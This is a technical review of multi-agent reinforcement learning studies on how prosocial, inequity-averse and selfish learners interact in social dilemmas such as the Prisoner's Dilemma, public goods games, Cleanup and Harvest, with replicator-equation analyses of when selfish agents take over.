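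Each population had eight agents of one type and one of each other type. A population with a prosocial majority therefore had 11 prosocial agents, four antisocial ones and one selfish learner. When utilitarian or kindness agents were in the majority, about 70% of moves were cooperative by the end of training. With a deontological majority, the share was about 60%, even though the deontological agents learned to cooperate almost all the time.

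Cooperation was missing because of the partners that deontological agents chose. They learned to pick defectors, mostly anti-utilitarian and aggressive agents, which then exploited them. An agent that never plays with a cooperator can't break a rule against betraying one. This was an advantage in the experiment because agents chose a random move in 5% of games, so even a fully trained deontological agent defected by accident in about 2.5%. These accidents would reduce its training reward by an average of 0.125 per game with cooperative partners, but not at all with defectors.

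The choice led to very low game payoffs. A cooperator gets 0 if its partner defects, while each player gets 1 if both defect and 3 if both cooperate. Deontological agents had the lowest game payoffs of all nine types, and the prosocial types generally earned less than the selfish and antisocial ones. Yet deontological agents often scored very well on their own training reward, especially when they were the majority, so a designer who looked only at training curves would have no reason to suspect that their game payoffs were low.

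The selfish learner mostly defected in every population except the one with an equality majority, where it cooperated about 40% of the time. Among utilitarian agents it cooperated more at first, but its cooperation rate fell to about 10% in the second half of training.

Tennant and colleagues attribute this to the equality agents, which also cooperated about 40% of the time. The reward function may explain how. An equality agent gets 1 if both players cooperate or both defect, and 0 if only one defects, so it does best by matching its partner. If it uses the partner's last move as a guide, it will defect in later games against a selfish agent that defects. Utilitarian and kindness agents cooperate whatever their partner did, so a selfish agent loses little by exploiting them.

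Although the equality agents steered the selfish learner, overall cooperation was lower than with any other prosocial majority. The equality agents never learned to cooperate fully, because mutual defection satisfies them as well as mutual cooperation does. The poorer player in each game did fairly well, since there was little exploitation. Partner choice also gave selfish agents some reason to cooperate, as others might then choose them more often. The result may therefore not carry over to groups where agents can't choose partners.

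### One prosocial agent among three selfish learners

Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, trained one prosocial agent alongside three selfish learners for 30,000 episodes of 100 steps each. They used a small version of Cleanup on an 8 × 8 map. Agents had no beam for punishing others, and they had to stand on a piece of waste to clean it, which made cleaning harder than in the usual game.

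A group of four selfish learners earned almost nothing. Replacing one of them with an agent trained on the group's total reward got apples growing and raised the group's return considerably. But that agent did all the cleaning and earned nothing, while the three selfish learners shared all the apples.

The researchers then replaced the group-reward agent with LASE, an agent that could give others part of its own reward. LASE learned to give partners more when their actions helped it more. One of the three selfish learners started cleaning, while LASE and the other two collected apples. The group earned about as much as before, but the prosocial agent now had some reward left after its gifts.

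The agent earned nothing, but it would have earned almost nothing in an all-selfish group too, so its shortfall was close to zero. It gave others a large benefit while giving up little itself. The deontological agents were worse off in this respect, since each exploited move earned them 1 less than defecting would have.

The exploitation loss is harder to judge, because a group-reward agent can end up with no reward even without selfish partners. When Kong and colleagues trained four group-reward agents together, two earned nothing because they worked for the other two. A group-reward agent's average reward would still be higher in such a group than among selfish partners, so selfish partners do cause a loss on average, but part of the problem is that the training reward ignores who gets the apples.

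For a designer who cares only about the group's total reward, the group-reward agent did as well as LASE and was simpler to build. It would be a poor choice if the agent's own reward mattered too, for instance because the designer retires agents with low rewards. In a larger version of Cleanup, where one cleaner isn't enough, the agent might earn nothing and the group might still do badly.

### The selfish learner's best reply

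These results depend mostly on the selfish learner's best reply to a cooperator, meaning the action that brings it the most reward while the other agent cooperates. In the Stag Hunt, the best reply to a hunter is to hunt, so a prosocial agent can lead its partner to a better outcome for both. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best reply is to defect, and in Cleanup, it is to stay in the orchard once another agent is cleaning. Making the prosocial agent more altruistic doesn't change any of these replies.

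Small changes to the five-player game can change the best reply. Suppose contributions are lost unless enough agents contribute, and the payoffs are otherwise unchanged.

| Contributions needed | Other agents contributing | Selfish agent contributes | Selfish agent keeps its unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original game) | 4 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Five | 4 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Three | 4 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Three | 2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

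If all five contributions are needed, the game becomes a Stag Hunt. Four reliable contributors give the selfish learner a reason to contribute too, and each player receives 2.0.

If three contributors are needed, the best reply depends on how many others contribute. With two reliable contributors, one of the three selfish learners gains 0.2 by becoming the third. Adding a third reliable contributor removes that incentive. The group total is 8 in both cases, because the extra altruist only replaces the contribution a selfish learner would have made. In Cleanup, a prosocial agent that keeps the river clean can also leave its partners with no reason to help. Adding altruists to such a game may therefore increase cooperation less than the designer expects.

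The best test of this explanation is an earlier experiment that varied the game but not the agents. In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) paired a selfish learner with each of several moral types for 10,000 rounds and repeated each pairing 100 times. The table shows the selfish learner's results against four moral types: utilitarian, deontological, kindness, and a combination of kindness and equality. All four types learned to cooperate in every game. The Volunteer's Dilemma is another name for Chicken.

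| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Volunteer's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish agent's payoff if it cooperates / defects | 3 / 4 | 4 / 5 | 5 / 4 |
| Runs ending in exploitation | 100% | 56–57% | at most 43% |
| Runs ending in mutual cooperation | 0% | over 40% | over 55% |
| Exploited partner's payoff | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Payoff if both defect | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The explanation fits the ranking better than it fits the details. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, the selfish learner gains 1 by defecting on a cooperator, exactly as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, yet it cooperated in over 40% of runs. In the Stag Hunt, it exploited its partner in up to 43% of runs, even though this lowered its own reward. Based on the first row, a selfish learner that always found its best reply would exploit its partner in every run of the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Volunteer's Dilemma, and in no runs of the Stag Hunt.

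Early training probably explains much of the gap. Both agents began by acting at random and explored less over time. Against a partner that cooperates half the time, defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma gives an average of 3 and cooperating gives 2. In the other two games, both actions give an average of 3. A selfish learner in those games got no clear signal about which action was better until its partner had begun to cooperate consistently. By then it was exploring less, so its choice may have depended partly on luck. This is a reason to expect different results when selfish learners join a prosocial group that has already been trained.

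The last two rows of the table show how exploitation affects a cooperator's payoff. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, an exploited cooperator still earns more than it would if both players defected, while in the other two games it earns less. This comparison determines whether the prosocial agent would be better off giving up on cooperation, while the selfish learner's incentive to free-ride depends on its best reply.

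A Schelling diagram can help a designer predict, before training a mixed group, whether selfish learners will free-ride or cooperate. If it shows greed, they will free-ride on a mostly prosocial group. If it shows only fear, enough prosocial agents can make cooperation the better choice for the rest. Kong and colleagues found greed in their version of Cleanup and fear in their version of the Stag Hunt. Xu and colleagues prove that in two-player games, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium without any altruism if a player gains nothing by defecting on a cooperator. Otherwise it requires some altruism, which the selfish player in a mixed pair lacks.

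The prediction can fail when a cooperator's behaviour depends on what the selfish learner does. The selfish learner's best reply then depends on how its partners will respond, and it can be to cooperate even in a Prisoner's Dilemma. This may have happened among the equality agents. LASE's payments also changed the best reply, by making cleaning worth more to one selfish learner than the apples it gave up.

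### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated any of these experiments directly, and larger runs with mixed groups are scarce. Recent studies of prosocial training mostly give every agent in a group the same preference. For example, Willis and colleagues reduced the self-interest of all their agents at once, and Mohamed and colleagues compared groups that each had a single type of preference. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo and colleagues put five different agents in one game, but the agents were language models, not reinforcement learners with known training rewards.

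*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) studies populations in which all agents are selfish but learn at different speeds. The agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma using strategies that react to a partner's moves, and each adjusts its strategy to increase its payoff against the whole population. Pairs of such learners typically end up defecting, but a population with enough variation in learning rates can reach cooperation. Researchers who mix prosocial and selfish learners should therefore also train an all-selfish population with the same learning rates. Otherwise they might credit the prosocial agents with cooperation that selfish learners would have reached anyway.

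The four existing studies together also don't show how many free-riders a prosocial population can tolerate. Kong and colleagues had three selfish learners in a group of four. Tennant and colleagues had either one or eight in a population of 16, always alongside antisocial agents. Peysakhovich and Lerer varied how many of five agents were selfish, but only in Stag Hunts, where agents gain nothing by free-riding. None of the other three studies raised the number of selfish learners step by step while keeping everything else the same.

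## Finding the share of selfish learners at which cooperation fails

The share of selfish learners in a population can grow in two ways. People may copy or deploy the agents that earn the most. For example, a company might replace its ten lowest-earning agents each month with copies of its ten highest-earning ones. An existing agent may also drop its prosocial preference, for instance if its owner retrains it with λ = 0. Both changes are driven by the agent's own reward, because an owner who wants the agent itself to earn more won't be persuaded by a high training reward.

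The two changes involve different comparisons. Within one group of the five-player game, a selfish agent earns 1.0 more than a contributor, but a contributor that switches to being selfish gains only 0.6. If groups form at random in a large population, the average selfish agent also earns 0.6 more than the average prosocial agent, because the prosocial agent gets back 0.4 from its own contribution. The difference is 0.66 in a population of 30 and 1.0 in a population of five, where everyone is always in the same group.

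### The replicator equation

The standard description of how a better-paid type spreads is the replicator equation. With two types, it is

rate of change of p = p × (1 − p) × (selfish mean own reward − prosocial mean own reward)

where p is the selfish share. The share rises while selfish agents earn more and falls while they earn less. It changes slowly when either type is rare, because there are then few agents to copy or few left to convert. Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke (2013), in *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games*, work out what the equation implies for groups of any size. They assume a very large population whose groups form at random. Non-random grouping can change the results considerably.

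In the original five-player game, selfish agents have an advantage of 0.6 whatever their share of the population. The ratio of selfish to prosocial agents therefore grows by a factor of e^0.6 = 1.82 per time unit. The selfish share takes ln(99)/0.6 = 7.7 time units to rise from 1% to 50%, as the ratio goes from 1/99 to 1, and another 7.7 to reach 99%. The length of a time unit depends on how readily people respond to a difference in reward, so these times can't be converted to days or years until somebody measures that.

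### Three games with different outcomes

Two variants of the five-player game lead to different outcomes. In the first, each agent gets 2 only if all five contribute. In the second, each agent gets 2 if at least one contributes. In both variants, an agent that doesn't contribute also keeps its unit, which is worth 1, or half the benefit. Suppose for now that prosocial agents always contribute and selfish agents never do. Each cell of the table gives the mean reward of a prosocial agent, then that of a selfish one.

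| Selfish share | Original game | All five needed | One volunteer needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.84 / 2.44 | 1.31 / 1.00 | 2.00 / 3.00 |
| 20% | 1.68 / 2.28 | 0.82 / 1.00 | 2.00 / 3.00 |
| 50% | 1.20 / 1.80 | 0.13 / 1.00 | 2.00 / 2.88 |
| 80% | 0.72 / 1.32 | 0.00 / 1.00 | 2.00 / 2.18 |
| 90% | 0.56 / 1.16 | 0.00 / 1.00 | 2.00 / 1.69 |

The original game has no threshold. Selfish agents earn more at every share, so even a few of them eventually take over. As they spread, their mean reward falls from 2.58 when they make up 1% of the population to 1.02 when they make up 99%.

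If all five contributions are needed, a prosocial agent gets 2 only when its four partners are all prosocial, which happens with probability (1 − p)⁴. A selfish agent always gets 1. The two earn the same when (1 − p)⁴ = 1/2, or p = 16%. Below that share, selfish agents earn less and die out. Above it, they take over and cooperation collapses completely. This is an invasion threshold in the strict sense, and it depends heavily on group size and on how large the contribution is relative to the benefit. It would be 7% with groups of ten, and 44% with groups of five and a contribution worth only a tenth of the benefit.

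If one volunteer is enough, a prosocial agent always gets 2. A selfish agent gets 3 unless all four of its partners are selfish too, in which case it gets 1. If a share p of the population is selfish, this happens with probability p⁴, so the two types earn the same when p⁴ = 1/2, or p = 84%. Selfish agents spread when they are less common than that and decline when they are more common, so the population settles at 84% selfish. Cooperation survives, but 42% of groups have no volunteer. Agents earn an average of 2.0, the same as if all five always contributed. The average would be highest, at 2.45, if 56% of agents were selfish, because a group needs only one volunteer.

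Many tasks need several contributors but not all of them. Suppose a task needs three of five, so that contributing makes a difference only if exactly two partners also contribute. Based on the formula in *Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas* (2013), with its reward term left out, the average gain from contributing is the probability of that event times the benefit, minus the cost. With random groups, the probability is at most 0.375. If the cost is half the benefit, selfish agents therefore take over from any starting share. If the cost is a quarter of the benefit, the selfish share settles at 29% if it starts below 71%, and cooperation collapses if it starts above that. A designer who sees the share stay at 29% for a long time might not realise that an influx of selfish agents large enough to push it above 71% would end cooperation.

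### Reading the outcome off a Schelling diagram

This calculation requires only a Schelling diagram. The gap between the diagram's two curves, C(x) − D(x), is what an agent gains by cooperating when x of its partners cooperate. Peña and colleagues prove that the signs of these gaps determine the outcome whenever the curves cross at most once.

The right-hand end of the diagram shows a selfish newcomer in a prosocial population, and selfish agents can invade if D is higher there. The left-hand end shows a prosocial newcomer among selfish agents, which can't establish itself if D is higher there.

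| Where D is higher | Incentive to defect | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | fear and greed | selfish agents take over |
| Only on the left | fear | a threshold |
| Only on the right | greed | a stable mix |
| At both ends, with C higher between them | fear and greed | takeover, or a stable mix with a threshold above it |

In the last row, the signs aren't enough, and the outcome depends on the size of the gaps.

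The point where the curves cross only approximates the threshold. When all five contributions are needed, straight lines drawn between the points cross at 3.5 cooperating partners out of four, which suggests a threshold of 12.5% selfish partners, but the actual threshold is 16%. The two differ because random groups vary in how many selfish agents they contain. With 16% selfish agents on average, half of all prosocial agents still have four prosocial partners.

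*Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games* (2026) finds the same three basic outcomes in games where returns aren't proportional to contributions. A threshold can exist when each further contribution is worth more than the last, and a stable mix can exist when each is worth less.

Measured diagrams therefore allow some predictions. Greed in the language-model version of Cleanup should lead to a stable mix of cleaners and free-riders. Fear in the SocialJax version of Harvest suggests a threshold share of selfish learners above which cooperation fails. In the later version of Harvest, where defecting always earned more, selfish agents should take over. All three predictions assume that the agents keep behaving as they did when the researchers drew the diagrams.

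### Measuring the threshold with trained agents

Learners usually change their behavior, so a designer has to retrain the group for each number of selfish members. This is a small case of using simulations to fill in the payoff table of a game too complex to solve on paper, a method that Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024) survey in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*. The table needs one row for each possible combination of how many members of each type are in the group, and each row records the average reward of each type present.

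1. Train groups of N agents with k = 0, 1, 2 and so on up to N selfish learners. Keep the game, the training time and the exploration settings the same, and train several groups at each k.
2. Record each type's mean own reward once training has levelled off.
3. Plot both types' rewards against k, then move the selfish curve one step to the left. In a group with k selfish learners, a prosocial agent has k selfish partners but a selfish learner has only k − 1.
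4. Look for a crossing. If the prosocial curve is higher when there are few selfish partners and lower when there are many, there is a threshold.
5. To express it as a share of the population, average each curve over the numbers of selfish partners that an agent would meet at a given p, and find the p at which the averages are equal.

The third step is easy to forget and can reverse the conclusion. For example, when all five contributions are needed, the selfish agent in a group with k = 1 earns 1 and the contributors earn 0. Selfish agents earn more than prosocial ones in every mixed group. But prosocial agents earn more on average up to a selfish share of 16%, because many of them are in groups with no selfish member.

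Retraining can also move the threshold. In the same game, a lone selfish learner with four reliable contributors should learn to contribute, since that earns it 2 instead of 1. If it does, but selfish learners never contribute when a group has two or more of them, prosocial agents do better up to a selfish share of about 33%, twice the threshold with agents that never contribute. Retraining can lower the threshold instead, for instance if prosocial agents learn to stop contributing, as agents with fairness preferences may. The SocialJax diagrams show neither effect because they come from frozen agents.

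Five agents of two types can form six compositions, and each needs many training runs. If rewards vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5, it takes about 50 runs of each composition before a difference of 0.2 between two mean rewards equals two standard errors. Estimating the rewards for some compositions from neighbouring ones saves computation but can be inaccurate. In an auction example, Wellman and colleagues estimated a payoff of 47.85 this way, while 10,000 simulations gave 50.48. The error would be far worse near a sharp threshold. When all five contributions are needed, averaging the prosocial agents' rewards with zero and two selfish learners gives an estimate of 1.0 for one selfish learner, but the true value is 0.

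Adding a third type, such as a fairness-minded agent, raises the number of compositions from six to 21, and there may no longer be a single threshold. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018) applies the replicator equation to three strategies that people often used in a game where players split 100 units five ways. Each strategy beat one of the others and lost to the other, so their predicted shares cycled.

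The closest published example of such a sweep with learning agents uses pairs rather than larger groups. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, compared a selfish learner with one that tries to raise the pair's total payoff when the two payoffs are close and to narrow the gap when they aren't. They simulated every pairing of the two types in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and put the average payoffs into the replicator equation.

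The outcome depended on how long the agents learned before their payoffs were compared. With fewer than about 20 learning steps, selfish learners took over whatever their starting share. With somewhat more steps, the outcome depended on whether their starting share was above a threshold. After about 60 steps, the other type took over even if it started as one learner in a thousand. A designer who stops training early could therefore find that selfish learners win in a game where they would eventually lose. Learners that cared only about the total payoff, as team-reward agents do, tended to cooperate unconditionally while their selfish partners defected.

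### Households that trade time slots

Brooks, Powers and Borg (2020), in *A mechanism to promote social behaviour in household load balancing*, simulated 96 households that could switch between being selfish and social. Each day, each household asks for four one-hour slots to run appliances, receives slots at random, and then tries to swap the ones it doesn't want. A selfish household accepts a swap only if it gains a slot it asked for. A social household also accepts swaps that help the other household and make no difference to itself.

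At the end of each day, some households each compare themselves with another chosen at random. If the other household got more of the slots it wanted, the first household copies its type with a probability equal to the difference in satisfaction. The researchers started with half the households selfish and averaged the results of 50 runs of 500 days each.

When social households accepted every harmless swap, selfish households persisted, often at close to half the population. Selfish households got more of their preferred slots than they would have among themselves, while social households got fewer. Social households began to take over when a day allowed 50 swaps, but above 150 the balance could shift towards selfish ones. A share that stays near its starting point of 50% is weak evidence of a stable mix, because it could also mean that neither type had much of an advantage. That is plausible,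 since a household loses so little by accepting a harmless swap.

The researchers then let social households keep track of favours and accept a harmless swap only from a household that had previously done them a favour. With this rule, selfish households practically disappeared once agents could copy each other. Tracking also slowed cooperation, because social households acted like selfish ones until they owed some favours. An all-social population that accepted every harmless swap could reach near-optimal satisfaction on the first day, while one that tracked favours needed about 100 days. Even in mixed populations, tracking raised overall satisfaction only slightly, though it did much more to protect the social households.

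The protection was also less reliable than it first looked. In a follow-up, *Promoting Social Behaviour in Reducing Peak Electricity Consumption*, Brooks, Powers and Borg (2022) replaced evenly spread demand with data from British homes, where many people want electricity at the same hours. Each run continued until one type of agent was gone. With even demand, favour-trackers took over in all 100 runs, but with realistic demand the result depended on population size.

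| Households | Runs won by favour-trackers (of 100) |
|---|---|
| 24 | 84 |
| 72 | 82 |
| 96 | 56 |
| 144 | 11 |
| 192 | 1 |

In larger populations, any two households trade with each other less often, so favours take longer to build up. A household could also exploit the system by turning selfish, because it kept the favours others owed it and could spend them without returning any.

That loophole probably explains why faster copying helped the selfish type. Brooks and colleagues varied how strongly households responded to differences in satisfaction, using 96 households with two patterns of demand. Favour-trackers won all 100 runs when the response was weakest and 25 when it was strongest. In the replicator equation, a stronger response speeds up the change but can't alter who wins. Replacing poorly performing agents very aggressively may therefore damage cooperation more than the equation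 suggests.

Every run ended with a single type of agent, as in a game with a threshold. But all the runs started at 50% selfish, so the experiment doesn't show where the threshold is. The researchers would have to repeat it from several starting shares to find out.

### Learners that reproduce and die

Households in these simulations switched between two fixed rules. *Evolutionary Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Group Social Dilemmas* (Mintz and Fu, 2024) studies agents that also learn during their lives. They are Q-learners, which keep a running estimate of the reward from each action and usually choose the action with the higher estimate. A temperature parameter sets how often they try the other one. On every step, each agent has a small chance of dying. Another agent's offspring then takes its place, and agents with higher average payoffs are more likely to be the parent.

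All the agents in the model are selfish, so it doesn't give a threshold for selfish learners. The trait agents pass on is their temperature, which controls how much they explore. Selection pushed temperature up, down or towards a value in between, depending on how the group's return grew with the number of contributors. This shows that selection can act on how agents learn as well as on what they value. If selfish agents in a population also explore less, they may spread for that reason alone, so the sweep should keep exploration settings equal.

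Mintz and Fu also give an equation for how one Q-learner's chance of contributing, x, changes when it doesn't look ahead:

rate of change of x = x(1 − x) × (reward for contributing − reward for keeping − T × ln(x / (1 − x)))

The last term, in which T is the temperature, pulls the agent towards choosing at random. Without it, this is the replicator equation applied to a single agent's actions. In the original five-player game the reward difference is −0.6, so x settles at 1/(1 + e^(0.6/T)), which is 23% at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.2% at 0.1. When selfish learners contribute 23% of the time, the cause may therefore be random exploration.

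In simulations, selfish Q-learners sometimes contributed far more than this equation predicts. In one five-player game, each contribution returned 0.9 units to every player, so a contributor lost only 0.1. At a temperature of 0.5, the equation predicts a contribution rate of 45%, but agents with a high learning rate reached about 85% after 500 rounds. This is probably because fast learners judge an action mostly by the last reward it brought. When most of the group contributes, an agent gets a good reward for contributing but still has an old, low estimate of the reward for keeping its unit. Better exploration could correct that estimate and end the cooperation.

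### When selfish learners start to cooperate

Selfish learners can also cooperate because doing so raises their own payoff. In *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*, McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2021) simulated 1,000 selfish learners in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where each agent received 3 per round for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. Each agent's strategy set its chance of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round. After an encounter of about 10,000 rounds, both agents adjusted their strategies slightly in a direction that would have raised their own payoff against that partner.

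When the same two agents always met, most pairs ended up defecting and the average payoff stayed only slightly above 1. When agents got a random partner for every encounter, the average payoff first fell but then rose to 3, the highest possible. Most agents moved towards defection early on because most partners didn't respond to what they did. But a few agents still returned cooperation and punished defection. Cooperating earned more against these agents, so the defectors gradually learned to cooperate, and the population became somewhat more forgiving.

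This recovery requires long encounters, changing partners and a large enough pool of partners. It also requires varied strategies at the start, because a population that starts with only unconditional defectors can't escape defection. This is a serious limitation for anyone adding selfish learners that have already trained among other defectors. The recovery also failed in dilemmas where the pair's total payoff is lower when one player cooperates and the other defects than when both defect.

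Suppose cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by c and raises its partner's by b. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* finds that a selfish agent gains by cooperating more often if its partner's reciprocity is above c/b. Reciprocity is the partner's probability of cooperating after the agent cooperates, minus its probability of cooperating after the agent defects. It is 1 for tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, and 0 for an agent that always cooperates.

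The simulations had 2,500 selfish agents, each playing all the others, and the benefit of cooperation was twice its cost. When everyone learned at the same speed, the whole population ended up defecting. When speeds ranged from about a twentieth of the average to about twice the average, the population settled on a generous version of tit-for-tat that forgives about half of all defections. Nearly everyone stopped forgiving at first in both cases, but when speeds varied, the slow learners kept reciprocating at a high rate long enough for the others to learn that cooperating with them increased their payoffs. After random disturbances, agents with varied speeds returned to reciprocating cooperation in all 500 simulations, and agents with equal speeds never did.

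Variation in speed isn't necessary, because a little random noise in learning also led a population with equal speeds to cooperate. But cooperation still requires a repeated game between pairs, varied starting strategies and a benefit large enough relative to the cost. The agents also know exactly which change would raise their payoff against the whole population, whereas a reinforcement learner has to estimate this from experience. With only ten agents, the outcome varied from run to run.

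*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning can lead self-interested agents to cooperate if they value the future more than the short-term gain from defecting. In *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), 200,000 ordinary selfish learners in a Stag Hunt settled on hunting alone, while learners that took their partners' learning into account all hunted the stag. In mixed populations, enough of these learners could shift the ordinary ones towards hunting the stag.

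The condition on reciprocity carries over roughly to the five-player game if the group plays it repeatedly. Contributing lowers an agent's payoff by 0.6 in that round. Suppose it also raises each of the four partners' probability of contributing in the next round by r. Each extra contribution adds 0.4 to the agent's payoff, so its expected gain is 1.6r, which exceeds the loss if r is above 0.375. This ignores discounting and further reactions among the partners. If only two partners respond, r must be above 0.75, and if only one does, the gain can never exceed the loss. For altruists with a fixed weight, r is 0, so they give a selfish learner no reason to contribute.

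## Altruism or fairness as a defence against exploitation

An altruist that puts a fixed weight on others' rewards keeps giving no matter what its partners do. An agent that dislikes unequal outcomes may stop, because the inequality it faces depends on how many of its partners contribute. Stopping limits the agent's loss but also ends any cooperation that depended on that agent.

### When an inequity-averse agent contributes

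Suppose a share f of an agent's partners free-ride in the five-player game and the rest contribute. If the agent contributes too, it falls 1 behind each free-rider, so its envy penalty is αf. If it keeps its unit, it gains 1 − m = 0.6 and draws level with the free-riders, but it is now 1 ahead of each contributor, so its guilt penalty is β(1 − f). Contributing is at least as good if β(1 − f) − αf ≥ 1 − m, or

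f ≤ (β + m − 1) / (α + β)

With β = 0.9 and no envy (α = 0), the agent tolerates a free-rider share of up to 0.3/0.9 = 1/3. Among four partners, it therefore tolerates one free-rider (1/4) but not two (1/2). With α = β = 0.9, the limit falls to 0.3/1.8 = 1/6, so even one free-rider is too many. Envy makes the agent less tolerant because contributing leaves it with less than the free-riders.

| Free-riding partners (of 4) | Smallest β with no envy | Smallest β if α = β |
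|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | none |
| 3 | 2.4 | none |
| 4 | none | none |

Fehr and Schmidt derive the same condition in Proposition 4 of *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*. They assume that people feel envy at least as strongly as guilt, and that the weight on guilt, β, is below 1, since someone with β = 1 would throw away a dollar to reduce a lead over another person. Under these assumptions, nobody contributes if the number of players with β below 1 − m, divided by N − 1, is greater than m/2. In the five-player game, m/2 is 0.2, and a single selfish player makes the ratio 1/4. One selfish player is therefore enough to end all contributions, however guilty the other four would feel.

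The agent with α = β = 0.9 fits this result. The agent with guilt alone tolerates a free-rider only because it breaks the assumption about envy. A designer isn't limited to values that are plausible for people, and could make an agent that tolerates two free-riders by setting β = 1.5 with no envy.

The human evidence agrees with the prediction but provides little evidence about the reason for it. In the experiments Fehr and Schmidt collected on public goods games without punishment, 73% of the 1,042 subjects contributed nothing in the final round, which would also be expected if people were simply selfish. Wolff (2017) finds that groups of real people have equilibria with positive contributions far more often than Fehr and Schmidt's parameters imply, so it remains unclear why contributions don't settle at those equilibria.

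Inequity-averse agents can also fail to cooperate when no selfish learner is present. If nobody else contributes, f is 1 and no value of β makes contributing worthwhile. If untrained agents contribute half the time, f averages 0.5, which is above the limit of 1/3 for agents with β = 0.9 and no envy. Five such agents would start by learning to keep their units, even though each would contribute if the others did. Altruists with λ = 0.5 don't have this problem, because contributing is worthwhile for them from the first episode.

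### The price of a capped loss

The table compares groups in which every prosocial agent has the same preference and has had time to respond to the selfish agents. Each cell gives a prosocial agent's own reward, then the group total. Inequity-averse agents are assumed to cooperate whenever cooperation is stable.

| Selfish agents | Altruists, λ = 0.5 | Guilt only, β = 0.9 | Guilt and envy, α = β = 0.9 |
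|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 / 10 | 2.0 / 10 | 2.0 / 10 |
| 1 | 1.6 / 9 | 1.6 / 9 | 1.0 / 5 |
| 2 | 1.2 / 8 | 1.0 / 5 | 1.0 / 5 |
| 3 | 0.8 / 7 | 1.0 / 5 | 1.0 / 5 |
| 4 | 0.4 / 6 | 1.0 / 5 | 1.0 / 5 |

Fairness guarantees the agent at least 1.0, which is what it would earn in an all-selfish group. This guarantee only helps when there are three or more selfish agents. With only one, the envious agents each give up 0.6 to avoid being exploited, which leaves them worse off than altruists, and the group loses 4 of the 9 units it would otherwise have earned.

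On the other hand, the free-rider now earns 1.0 instead of 2.6. It would have earned 2.0 by contributing, so a selfish learner that could connect its own choice with its partners' response would have a reason to contribute. Fehr and Schmidt make this point about the Prisoner's Dilemma. When a selfish player and one averse to being ahead choose at the same time, both defect. But if the selfish player moves first, it does better to cooperate, because a second player who is averse enough to being ahead will match its choice. Teyssier (2010), in *Inequity and Risk Aversion in Sequential Public Good Games*, found that people who disliked being ahead free-rode less and reciprocated more than others when they moved second.

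Learning agents are slower to respond. If the prosocial agents need thousands of episodes to stop contributing, a selfish learner gets 2.6 for most of that time, and by the end it is unlikely to learn that its own free-riding made them stop.

### Envy with a way to punish

Envy is a better defence against free-riding when an agent can punish a free-rider without withdrawing its own contribution. Fehr and Schmidt add a second stage to the game, in which every player sees what the others contributed and can pay c for each unit by which it reduces another player's payoff.

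Suppose one agent in the five-player game free-rides, and an envious contributor considers taking 1 unit from it. The fine costs the contributor c and shrinks its gap to the free-rider by 1 − c, but it also puts the contributor c further behind each of the three other contributors. It is worth paying if α(1 − c)/4 is greater than c + 3αc/4, which simplifies to

c < α / (4(1 + α))

With α = 4, an agent will fine another only if it gives up less than 0.2 for each unit the fine takes. Even an extremely envious agent won't give up more than 0.25. The fining beam in Cleanup and Harvest takes 1 from the agent that fires it and 50 from the agent it hits, so c is only 0.02, and an α of about 0.09 would be enough in the five-player game.

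At c = 0.02, the punisher takes 1.02 from the free-rider, which leaves each of them with about 1.58, less than the 2.0 the free-rider would have earned by contributing. Selfish agents that expect the fine therefore contribute, and in equilibrium nobody is fined. One punisher can be enough for the whole group if it also has a β of at least 0.6, since otherwise it wouldn't contribute itself. Envy therefore helps sustain cooperation when agents can punish, although it makes cooperation harder to sustain when they can't.

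In an experiment that Fehr and Schmidt use as a test, groups of four people played with m = 0.4. Roughly 80% contributed everything in the final round when they could punish, but most of the same people contributed close to nothing when they couldn't.

However, an envious punisher fines only those who earn more than it does. If nobody contributes, everyone earns 1.0 and nobody is fined. Fehr and Schmidt's model has this bad equilibrium too. They expect people to avoid it because full contribution is the obvious arrangement to settle on, but a reinforcement learner starting from random play has no sense of what is obvious.

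### Guilt in Cleanup and envy in Harvest

Hughes and colleagues tested the two penalties separately, in groups of five agents that all learned with the standard algorithm A3C. Their best results came from α = 5 and β = 0.05. Because β applies to smoothed rewards, even 0.05 is a strong penalty. At a decay factor of 0.95, a lead of one apple over everybody else adds up to a penalty of 1, which cancels the value of the apple.

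In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents earned a collective return well above that of selfish learners, and two of the five consistently cleaned large amounts of waste. Guilt helped only if most of the group had it, and agents that had only envy did no better than selfish ones.

In Harvest the pattern was reversed. Five guilty agents did slightly better than selfish learners, but envy improved results much more, even when only one agent in five was envious. That agent fined the others for over-harvesting, and the apples lasted. This is one of the few experiments in which a single prosocial agent changed the behaviour of a selfish majority, although the agent was prosocial only in a loose sense, since its only concern for the others was that they shouldn't be ahead.

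Each fine that hits its target reduces the group's total reward by 51, the equivalent of 51 apples, and Hughes and colleagues call the result grossly inefficient. Counting only apples eaten would overestimate how well the group did. The size of the envy weight probably contributed to the losses. At the same decay factor, a single rival's one-apple lead reduces the envious agent's reward by 5/4 × 20 = 25 over time, so the agent has a strong incentive to give up 1 to set that rival back by 50.

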